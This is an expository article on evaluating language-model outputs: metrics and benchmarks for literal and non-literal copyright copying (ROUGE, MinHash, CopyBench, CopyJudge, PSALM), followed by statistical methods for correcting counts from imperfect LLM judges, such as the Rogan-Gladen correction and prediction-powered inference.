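Computing the Jaccard similarity (J) of two texts exactly means comparing their full sets of sequences. MinHash instead estimates J using hash functions, each of which assigns a number to every sequence. The chance that both texts have the same lowest number equals J, so software can apply many hash functions and count how often the lowest numbers match. This makes it practical to check an output against a large library.

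The table shows the measures for the retelling and for a copy of the original with "wrote" changed to "pencilled". It gives the exact value of J, which MinHash would estimate.

| Measure | One word changed | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Longest common substring, words | 26 | 2 |
| Longest common substring, characters | 137 | 15 |
| Accumulated common substrings, words | 49 | 0 |
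| Jaccard similarity | 0.88 | 0 |

The single edit cuts the longest shared run of words almost in half because it falls in the middle of the passage. Accumulated common substrings count both halves, so a copied page with a few scattered edits still scores high on that measure. The retelling scores near zero on every measure. Its longest shared run is "her brother's", and most of the other shared words are common ones like "the" and "she".

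For the two ROUGE measures, He and colleagues report the share of outputs that score above 0.4. Their word-based measures cover only the first 100 words of an output. They found that copying usually starts early, so this cut-off may miss little copying when a model is continuing a passage from a novel. But it would be a poor choice for a chatbot that might quote a song after that point.

They then compare each result with two reference points. With r for the original model's result on a measure, s for the safe model's, and x for the result under test,

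normalised copying reduction = (r − x) / (r − s)

Suppose the longest shared run averages 20 words for the original model, 4 for the safe model and 8 with the new method. The reduction is (20 − 8) / (20 − 4), or 75%. He and colleagues call an average reduction of 75% across all six measures high protection. They compare against the safe model rather than zero because any two pieces of fluent English share some phrases. Because the score reflects average behaviour, a model could reach 75% and still occasionally recite a page.

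*HarmBench* (2024), which tests whether attacks can make a model produce harmful output, uses an LLM judge for most behaviours but text matching for copyright. The judge is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned with help from GPT-4, while the copyright classifier uses hashing to "directly assess whether copyrighted content was generated". Text matching makes sense for literal copying. Deciding whether a reply would help someone commit a crime takes interpretation, but software can check whether a reply reproduces a song by comparing it with the lyrics. A judge that wasn't given the lyrics would have to recall them. But text matching would miss the lighthouse story, which shares no three-word sequence with the novel.

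### Counting shared events and characters

In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) introduced what they believe was the first evaluation of non-literal copying by language models. The benchmark tests literal copying separately. It gives a model 200 words from one of 16 novels, asks it to continue, and compares the result with the novel's next 50 words. An output counts as a copy if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.8. The paper reports the share of copies rather than the average score because most outputs score low, so an average would obscure the few that score very high.

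The threshold is a policy choice, and it makes a large difference to what counts as a copy. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 70B reproduces about 25 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* exactly and then makes up dialogue. The output's ROUGE-L score is 0.612, so CopyBench doesn't count it as a copy, though it would count as one under the 0.4 threshold in *Anchored Decoding*. Another output repeats only the first 16 words of the original before it diverges, but it scores 0.430 and would also count as a copy under the lower threshold.

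The non-literal test uses 118 novels, all of them under copyright when the paper appeared, and works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a study guide's summary of the novel and lists about twenty significant events and the names of the characters.
2. The model under test receives a story opening based on one of the first five events, with instructions to write an original story.
3. Flan-T5-XL, a small language model, reads the story in segments of 128 tokens and checks each event on the list. An event counts as copied if it appears in any segment.
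4. Software searches the story for the characters' names, including first names and aliases, and ignores characters whose names were in the prompt.
5. The benchmark reports how many stories exceed five events, and how many exceed three characters.

Step 3 reverses claim-level verification. CopyBench splits the source into events and looks for each one in the answer. A match counts against the model here, whereas in FActScore it counts in the model's favor.

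Measuring only literal copying can overstate how well a defence works. MemFree decoding, a common defence, rejects any next word that would complete a sequence found in the protected books. On Llama 3 70B, it cut the literal copying rate from 10.5% to 0.6%, but copying of events and characters barely changed. The rate for events went from 6.9% to 7.2%, and the rate for characters from 15.6% to 15.5%.

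CopyBench's counts are still a crude stand-in for the legal question. The paper's examples include stories that models wrote from openings based on *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In one, Atticus takes Tom's case, the town turns on him, the jury convicts, and Tom dies trying to escape from prison. That story contains four events from the list, too few to count as event copying, and it doesn't count as character copying because the prompt had already named the main characters. Another story is mostly about childhood summers and contains only one listed event, but it counts as character copying because it names four characters. Many readers would call the story about the trial the closer retelling.

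The order of events doesn't affect the score either. CopyBench checks each event separately, so a story with six listed events in scrambled order scores the same as one that has them in the novel's order. Order does matter in the legal theory behind the test. Chen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, who located a story's protected pattern in "the sequence of events and the development of the interplay of the characters". The events also come from a summary, and a novel looks most like a set of unprotected ideas when it is summarized. Renaming a character defeats the character check completely, so the lighthouse story would score zero for characters because Ines has become Marta. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from their results.

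### Turning a legal test into prompts

A judge that sees both works can compare more than a list of events. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, built one for pictures, with models that can read images as well as text. They modelled it on abstraction-filtration-comparison, a test that American courts use for computer programs. A court using the test separates a program's general ideas from the particular way it carries them out, removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, and compares what is left. CopyJudge assigns these steps to models:

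1. Abstraction: a model describes both images in terms of composition, themes, colours, textures and distinctive details.
2. Filtration: another model reads the descriptions, identifies elements that are "likely unprotectable under copyright law", such as generic concepts and common patterns, and lists the original elements that remain.
3. Comparison: three copies of GPT-4o each look at the images and the filtered lists. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a reason.
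4. Debate: each copy reads the other two replies and may change its score. The debate stops when the three scores are close enough together, or after five rounds.
5. Final decision: another model reads the scores and reasons and gives the final score. The image counts as infringing if the score is above a threshold.

The judges in steps 3 and 5 also see pairs of images that people have already scored, three for each level of similarity from 0 to 5. These examples show the judges what people consider very similar. Liu and colleagues chose the infringement threshold that gave the highest F1 score (precision and recall combined) against human labels. In their largest dataset, an image counted as infringing if people had rated its similarity at 4 or 5. CopyJudge's threshold for that dataset therefore reflects what people see as a close resemblance, not a standard set by a court or lawyer.

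Most of the procedure would carry over to text. For the lighthouse story, the abstraction step might list a woman in a lighthouse, a falsified record, a brother's ship replaced by a wreck, an untimely knock, and an excuse about the door. The filtration step should remove the lighthouse and perhaps the knock, because both are common in stories. The comparison would then focus on the swapped ship and the excuse. The debate and the final decision wouldn't need to change.

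Filtration may be the hardest step. The prompt supplies only the two descriptions, so the model has to rely on its training to identify which elements are common in fiction. If it wrongly filters out the swapped ship as a stock device, the comparison will miss the strongest sign of copying. A text version would also need pairs of passages that people had scored for similarity, instead of pairs of images. Length is a bigger problem for text, because a model can process a whole picture at once but may not be able to process two novels together.

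Liu and colleagues also use CopyJudge as part of a blocker. When an image scores above the threshold, another model uses the judge's reasons to rewrite the prompt, the generator makes a new image, and the cycle repeats. In a test on 200 images that a generator had memorised, ten rounds of rewriting lowered the average infringement score from 0.869 to 0.468. But CopyJudge produced both the feedback and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from rewrites that suit this judge, and a person might see less of a change in the images.

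### PSALM's ten evaluators

PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun's framework designed around EU law, applies an LLM judge to pairs of passages. Six evaluators assess similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot structure, scene sequence and world building. Three cover the legal exceptions for parody, pastiche and quotation. The tenth covers scènes à faire, the stock elements that a genre largely dictates, such as castles in a medieval fantasy.

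All ten work in the same way. An evaluator breaks its subject into five or six tasks. For each task, the judge model (GPT-5-nano in the paper) receives both passages, a definition, a list of features to examine, and five verbal grades to choose from. A final prompt, the "judgement node", then gives the model the results of all the tasks with a percentage weight for each, and the model picks one of five verdicts and justifies it. Software converts the verdict into a number:

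| Verdict on similarity | Score |
|---|---|
| Clearly different or opposite | 0 |
| Somewhat different, with limited similarities | 0.3 |
| Moderately similar, with some notable differences | 0.5 |
| Very similar, with only minor differences | 0.8 |
| Identical or near-identical | 1.0 |

The ten evaluators together complete 58 tasks and make 10 final judgements for each pair of passages. This is far too slow for a blocker that must respond within milliseconds.

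The weights reflect a view about which parts of a story belong most clearly to its author:

| Evaluator | Highest weight | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view, closeness to the characters' minds | Addressing the reader |
| Character | Distinctive traits, development, relationships | Role, such as hero or mentor |
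| Plot structure | Order and causes of events, overall architecture | How the threads come together |
| Scene sequence | What happens in each scene and how it unfolds | Standard scene types |
| World building | Geography, rules of magic or technology | General internal logic |

Most low-weight features are close to unprotected ideas. Thousands of stories have a mentor, so finding one in both works counts for little. It counts for much more if both mentors have the same limp, the same dead son and the same quarrel with the hero.

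AIStorySimilarity, a 2024 system that Scharrenberg and Sun name as PSALM's closest predecessor, compares the meaning of two stories, including their plots, characters and themes. PSALM also compares how the stories are told, and adds evaluators for features that might make the similarity lawful.

#### The writing-style evaluator

The writing-style evaluator has six tasks. The table gives their weights and illustrative grades that a judge might choose for the two lighthouse passages.

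| Task | What the judge compares | Weight | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical complexity | Variety, length and formality of words, ignoring their meaning | 20–25% | Very similar (0.8) |
| Sentence structure | Sentence length and complexity | 20–25% | Moderately similar (0.5) |
| Rhythm and flow | Punctuation and pace | 15–20% | Moderately similar (0.5) |
| Rhetorical patterns | Questions, commands, repetition, parallel phrases | 15–20% | Very similar (0.8) |
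| Discourse organisation | Paragraphs and connecting words | 15–20% | Moderately similar (0.5) |
| Tone and voice | Personal or impersonal, assertive or hesitant | About 5% | Very similar (0.8) |

Scharrenberg and Sun give vocabulary and sentence structure the most weight because statistical studies of authorship have found that both help identify a writer. They give tone little weight because it varies with the topic and may reflect the genre more than the author.

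The weighted average of these grades is 0.635, with weights of 25% each for the first two tasks, 15% each for the next three and 5% for tone. Of the five possible verdicts, the closest is "moderately similar" (0.5), slightly ahead of "very similar" (0.8), so a careful judge would choose "moderately similar". But PSALM's software doesn't calculate the average. It gives the model the weights in a prompt and relies on the model to apply them. If the model chose "very similar" instead, the score would be 0.3 higher, even though the average is almost midway between the two values.

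A high score for writing style doesn't necessarily indicate copying. The vocabulary task explicitly ignores meaning, and two novelists who like plain words and short sentences could score high without having read each other. In Scharrenberg and Sun's experiment, English outputs averaged 0.18 to 0.30 on the two style evaluators before any training on the test books. A style score is easier to interpret alongside the scores for plot, character and scenes.

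#### The parody evaluator

The four remaining evaluators use the same numbers with the opposite meaning. A high score suggests that an exception may apply or that the similarity lies in stock material.

The parody evaluator follows *Deckmyn*, a 2014 judgment of the EU's highest court. Suppose a comedian writes a sketch in which Ines, now an office intern, forges her brother's parking permits by the glow of a photocopier, all in the novel's solemn prose. The judge would work through five tasks:

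1. Evocation: does the sketch clearly recall this particular novel? It does, through the name, the brother and the forgery by lamplight.
2. Noticeable difference: has the writer changed the substance, or only the surface? The setting, the stakes and the message are all new.
3. Humour: does the sketch use devices such as exaggeration, irony or absurdity? A photocopier in place of a lighthouse is absurd enough.
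4. Mockery or criticism: does it make fun of the novel, its author, a genre or society? It makes fun of the novel's solemnity.
5. Fair balance: is the amount of copying proportionate to the joke, and does the sketch avoid discriminating against a protected group?

Evocation and difference have the highest weights, humour and mockery come next, and fair balance has the lowest. The likely verdict on the sketch is "strong parody", which scores 1.0.

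The weighting can go wrong when one element is missing. Suppose the writer keeps the office setting but removes every joke, leaving a serious drama about an intern called Ines. The drama still does well on the two tasks with the highest weights, so the judge might reasonably call it a moderate parody. But under EU law, a work with neither humour nor mockery isn't a parody. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that their design lets a high grade on one task make up for a low grade on another, while in law a missing required element can defeat the whole defence. They suggest adding fixed rules in future versions.

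The pastiche evaluator has a different problem because the law has changed. It follows an opinion by an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the court, and gives the most weight to imitation of style and artistic skill. The court's definition, from April 2026, requires difference and artistic dialogue, but PSALM gives difference one of the lower weights and has no separate task for dialogue.

To score quotation, the judge checks whether the text reproduces passages, for what purpose and in what proportion, how it credits them, how it is likely to affect the market, and whether the original was already public. Plain copying can raise the quotation score by accident because it satisfies the first check. When a model in the experiment recited passages from its training data, its quotation scores rose to between a third and a half of the maximum.

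PSALM has no evaluators for several other exceptions, including teaching, research and incidental use. Scharrenberg and Sun note that it may therefore overstate the copyright risk of using a short excerpt in a lesson.

#### Weights and scores that the authors chose

Scharrenberg and Sun chose all the weights themselves, drawing on case law, legal commentary and literary theory, and did not calibrate them against decisions by courts or experts. They accept that other scholars might choose differently, but argue that anyone can read and change the weights, which is harder when a model judges infringement from a single prompt. The judge's grades also largely matched the intended ones on test pairs the project had written, which shows that it is consistent but not that lawyers would agree with it.

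They also chose the spacing of the scores, which rise in steps of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. According to the paper, these uneven gaps make a move into the highest or lowest category count for more than a move within the middle. This is only partly true, because a change from "very similar" to "near-identical" adds 0.2, less than the 0.3 for a change from "moderately similar" to "very similar".

The spacing affects averages, which Scharrenberg and Sun use to compare models. Suppose one model produces two passages moderately similar to the source, and another produces one clearly different passage and one nearly identical one. Both models average 0.5, but only the second has produced a passage that a publisher's lawyer would probably notice. Reporting the share of outputs above a threshold, as CopyBench does, would show the difference.

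### The lighthouse story under PSALM

The retelling scored very low on the overlap measures, but PSALM's evaluators would probably assess it very differently. The scores in this table are illustrative and do not come from a run of PSALM.

| Evaluator | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plot structure | 1.0 | The same events in the same order, with the same causes |
| Scene sequence | 1.0 | The same scene, unfolding in the same way |
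| Character | 0.8 | The same quick-witted forger protecting a brother, under a new name |
| Narrative voice | 0.8 | Both in the third person and the past tense, close to the heroine |
| Writing style | 0.5 | Similar vocabulary, different sentences |
| World building | 0.5 | A lighthouse and a port, with few details in either text |
| Scènes à faire | 0.3 | The knock at the door is a stock device, but the swapped ship is not |
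| Parody | 0 | No humour or mockery |
| Pastiche | 0 | No deliberate imitation of the novel's style |
| Quotation | 0 | No quoted passage |

The same pair scored 0.16 on ROUGE-L. The two results don't conflict, because ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording and the other result measures similarity in story. If the model had told the story in the first person, the narrative voice score would have fallen and the plot score would have stayed at 1.0. A text about the same lighthouse that imitated the author's style but described a quiet evening would score high on style and low on plot.

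PSALM reports these scores separately, or as averages for groups of evaluators, and has no rule for combining them into a decision. A developer who wanted to block risky outputs would have to write one. A rule that blocked every output with a plot score of 0.8 or more would block the lighthouse story, but also a plot summary in a book review, which is often lawful. Adding a condition for copyright exceptions would make the decision depend on the parody, pastiche and quotation scores, which have their own problems.

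The evaluator also needs the correct source passage. In their experiments, Scharrenberg and Sun knew the source passage in advance. In a live product, a user might receive the lighthouse story without anyone suspecting that *The Harbour Ledger* exists. Software would first have to search a library for possible sources, and a search based on shared wording would miss this one. Scharrenberg and Sun suggest searching by meaning and style, but leave it to future work. They also compare short passages, so their method could miss a novel that borrows another's structure across twenty chapters without following any one page closely.

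### Gathering evidence instead of assigning a label

One response to these difficulties is to have software gather evidence instead of issuing a verdict. *Copyright Detective* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that does this, because Zhang and colleagues consider the law too complex for a fixed label. The user supplies the original text, and the tool highlights matching passages in the model's output and counts matching, missing and extra words. It also displays several measures of similarity side by side, including ROUGE, Jaccard similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of meaning. Zhang and colleagues call the results a technical proxy for infringement and leave the legal decision to the relevant jurisdiction.

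The tool also repeats the same request many times, because a model's output varies between attempts. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 responses from each of several models to a request for the opening of a Harry Potter novel. GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-L scores never rose above about 0.1, but those for one version of Kimi K2 ranged from 0 to 1.0. Even a careful judge that graded only one Kimi K2 response could have made the model look perfectly safe or completely unsafe, so the spread of scores is much more informative than any one of them.

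Another part of the tool asks a model questions about a book's plot and characters, and uses an LLM judge to compare the replies with reference answers. Hallucination benchmarks grade short answers in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues treat accurate answers as a sign that the model has absorbed the book. Chen and colleagues measure almost the same ability in CopyBench and count it as a benefit, since copyright doesn't protect facts and users want correct answers about novels. Accurate answers may help show that a model had access to a work, but they are weak evidence, because a model can learn plot details from a review without having seen the novel.

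## What statistics says an imperfect judge can establish

A developer who knows how often a judge misses problems and how often it raises false alarms can correct the judge's count of problems with simple algebra. The correction depends on assumptions that can fail badly, especially when the judge makes different mistakes on different models.

### From the reported rate to the true rate

Let p be the true share of outputs with a problem, and q the share that the judge flags. Some flags are real problems that the judge catches, and the rest are acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. Adding the two gives

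q = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 book summaries, 5% of them contain a hallucination, and the judge has a recall and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Judge does not flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and precision is only 45/140, or 32%. But solving the equation for p gives

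p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

and with these numbers, p = (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

So this judge can be used to estimate the hallucination rate correctly, but it would be poor at blocking bad summaries, because about two thirds of the summaries it withheld would have no hallucinations. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

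*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate, p. For flagged problems, the raw rate is too high when p is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity) and too low when p is above it. This threshold is 50% for the judge in the example, and 25% for a judge with a recall of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9.

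Raw rates also make improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version of the model halves its hallucination rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 14% to 12%.

### How certain the corrected rate is

In practice, nobody knows a judge's exact recall and specificity. Developers estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues include it in their confidence interval. Write r for recall, s for specificity, n for the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of calibration examples with and without a problem. Then

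variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)²

and the 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

Suppose the developer calibrated the judge on 100 summaries with hallucinations and 100 without. The corrected rate is then 5%, plus or minus 7.5 percentage points. A rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0% to 12.5%, which is too wide to be much use.

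About 87% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Almost all the summaries are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects nearly the whole collection. If the judge graded a million summaries instead of 1,000, the margin would fall only from 7.5 points to 7.0. Labelling a better mix of examples would help more. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, the developer would use about 172 of the 200 labels on acceptable summaries, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

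But if people labelled 200 randomly chosen summaries and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 3 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Even when both are 0.9, the corrected judge does better only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. A corrected judge therefore helps least with rare problems, where a developer has to read the most outputs to find an example.

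Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They estimated six models' win rates with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

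### How a ranking can reverse

If the judge's recall and specificity are the same for every model, the reported rates put the models in the right order, apart from chance variation, even though the rates themselves are wrong. If the judge's error rates differ by model, the order can reverse.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 5% | 8% |
| Judge's recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
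| Judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Reported rate | 14.0% | 12.7% |

Model A hallucinates less but looks worse. This could easily happen if A adds more true details that are missing from the reference and the judge flags them as hallucinations.

Correcting each model's rate with the judge's specificity on that model recovers the true rates, 5% for A and 8% for B. But labelling outputs from every model is expensive, so a developer might measure the judge's specificity on A and use the same figure for B. B's corrected rate would then be 3.4%. A would look 1.6 points worse than B, up from 1.3 before the correction, when it is really 3 points better.

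*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared calibration put it 33.0 points behind. The corrected estimate had a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, so it looked conclusive even though it ranked the models in the wrong order.

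The correction formula divides by Youden's J, which is recall + specificity − 1, so a low J magnifies the error from any mismatch in calibration. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0. In the biology test, J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both. They should also state whether they corrected the scores and whether the models shared a calibration set. When J is low or differs a lot between models, researchers should make a weaker claim. However, good values don't guarantee a correct comparison. In mathematics, J was higher and the difference in J between the models was small enough to be due to chance. The two models were almost exactly tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma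 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee the correct ranking either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without more information, only a gap of over 20 points between two models would guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by just a few points, so ranking them reliably from agreement alone would require a rate above 99% for every model.

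Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model under test correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model comes last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking still changed substantially when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, to grade the top ten models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

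### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a count avoids estimating recall and specificity altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system. For an LLM judge, the developer runs the judge on a large number of outputs, N, and has people label a random sample of n outputs that the judge also grades. With f = 1 for an output the judge flags, y = 1 for one where a person finds a problem, and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

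p = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first average covers the N outputs that only the judge graded, and the second covers the labelled sample.

If people label 200 summaries that the earlier judge, with recall and specificity of 0.9, has also checked, they find 10 with hallucinations on average. The judge flags 9 of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, or 28 in all. The average human-minus-judge difference is (10 − 28) / 200, or −9 points. Adding that to the judge's overall flag rate of 14% gives an estimated hallucination rate of 5%.

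The 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

while the interval from the human labels alone is the average label ± 1.96 × √(Var(y)/n). When N is large, the judge therefore narrows the interval if the human-minus-judge difference varies less than the human labels do. Whether it does depends on the true rate as well as the judge. The table uses the same judge, 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts.

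| True rate | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.0 points | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 40% | ±6.8 points | ±4.5 points | ±4.2 points |

The judge helps a lot when the true rate is 40%, but at 5% its false alarms vary more than the labels do, so the plain method is worse than using the labels alone.

The last column uses the refinement in *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge a weight, λ:

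p = (average human label) + λ × (judge's average on the N outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1 it is the original method. Software chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.31 in the first row and 0.77 in the second. According to *PPI++*, tuning λ this way is essentially never worse than fixing it at 0 or 1.

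The tuned method cannot make up for a very bad judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7, just missed that value.

#### Which correction to use

The choice between Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference depends mostly on where the labels come from. Suppose the developer already has a labelled set in which half the summaries contain hallucinations, and the judge's misses and false alarms on it cancel out. The average human-minus-judge difference is then zero, so prediction-powered inference would leave the reported 14% unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it uses the judge's error rates on each kind of summary, not the share of each kind in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation and prefer Rogan-Gladen for that reason.

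When the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones being counted, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and also prove that the tuned version does as well as the best possible method for yes-or-no labels. A developer who can label a fresh random sample from each model should probably use the tuned version. Rogan-Gladen makes sense for an older labelled set with an artificial mix, if the judge's error rates on that set also hold for the new outputs.

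The guarantees are easy to break by accident. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with human labels on 200 summaries, it will look better on those summaries than on others, so the correction needs labels from new summaries. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these evaluations, warns that a confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who keeps labelling until the interval falls below a target width can't trust the final interval.

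Some newer methods relax these requirements or use more information about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and can let those rates differ between groups of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models by combining judge predictions with human comparisons, and uses earlier results to choose which human comparisons to collect next.

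### Grading a model that is better than the judge

All these methods need human labels, and Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many a judge can replace. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is grading, its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed. A developer who needs 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it, even with unlimited verdicts.

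The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. No unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference.
2. With ρ as the correlation between human labels and judge verdicts, that method makes each label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels.
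3. If the judge errs at least as often as the model does, ρ² is at most 1/2.
4. Each label is therefore worth at most two.

Step 3 is easier to understand in terms of flags. The judge's mistakes are its misses plus its false alarms, and the model's mistakes are the problems the judge misses plus the ones it catches. Misses count in both totals, so the judge errs at least as often as the model exactly when its false alarms equal or outnumber its catches, which means its precision is 50% or less. If the judge also flags a larger share of problems than of acceptable outputs, ρ² is at most recall × precision, so ρ² can't exceed 1/2 when precision is 50% or less.

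The judge in the running example is wrong on 10% of summaries. When it grades a model that hallucinates 5% of the time, the limit applies, and the gain is well below it. In that case, 200 human labels combined with 10,000 of the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 265 human labels alone. If the model hallucinates 40% of the time, the same 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts are as informative as about 525 human labels.

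The limit depends on how many grading mistakes the judge makes, not on whether it is newer or larger than the model under test. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit may not hold where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Many hallucination judges have this advantage because they get a source document or a reference answer, and the model under test may have had neither. But as models improve, judges need a larger advantage to escape the limit. If a model hallucinates in only 1% of its outputs, a judge that is wrong on 2% of its verdicts is still subject to the limit, although it agrees with people 98% of the time. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four times the value of the labels.

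In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert labels for some models but never fully doubled it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below that for the stronger Claude 3.5.

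Halving a labelling budget is still a considerable saving. But a few dozen labels and many judge verdicts will not be enough to grade a new and better model, because the number of labels needed stays at roughly the same order of magnitude.

### When there is no single right label

The corrections so far treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume either that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the instructions leave more than one label reasonable, a condition it calls rating indeterminacy. This differs from ordinary disagreement because a single careful person may think both labels are defensible.

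Suppose the publisher's description of *The Harbour Ledger*, the invented novel, says that Ines "risks everything", and a model writes that she risks prison. A rater could decide that the description supports this claim, because forging shipping records is a crime, or that it doesn't, because the description never mentions prison.

Most studies make raters pick one label, which hides the problem. Imagine that 60 of 100 raters choose "supported" and 40 choose "unsupported". Very different opinions could produce that result:

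| What the raters think | Only "supported" is reasonable | Only "unsupported" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Would accept "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm disagreement | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Widespread uncertainty (undecided raters split evenly) | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A cautious developer might want to flag any claim that most raters would accept labeling as unsupported. That rule flags the claim in the second row but not the one in the first, even though the forced choices are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions can't be recovered from forced choices unless raters are told what to do when several labels fit.

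This matters for choosing a judge because people and models may settle such cases differently. A judge might find the same claims ambiguous as the human raters do, but tend to label them "unsupported" where the raters tend to choose "supported". This would lower its agreement score even though it interpreted the claims as well as they did. Another judge might score well because it tends to label ambiguous claims the way the raters do, yet be worse at the developer's task.

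Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using labels that let raters select every reasonable answer. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement in a toxicity task, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. Mistral Small was the best judge when the comparison allowed for several reasonable labels.

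The existing datasets recorded only the one label each person was forced to choose, so the researchers simulated which other labels those people would have accepted. They varied the assumed amount of indeterminacy over the range they had measured in the models. The experiments show convincingly that the choice of judge can depend on the amount of indeterminacy, but they leave open the important question of how often it does with real raters.

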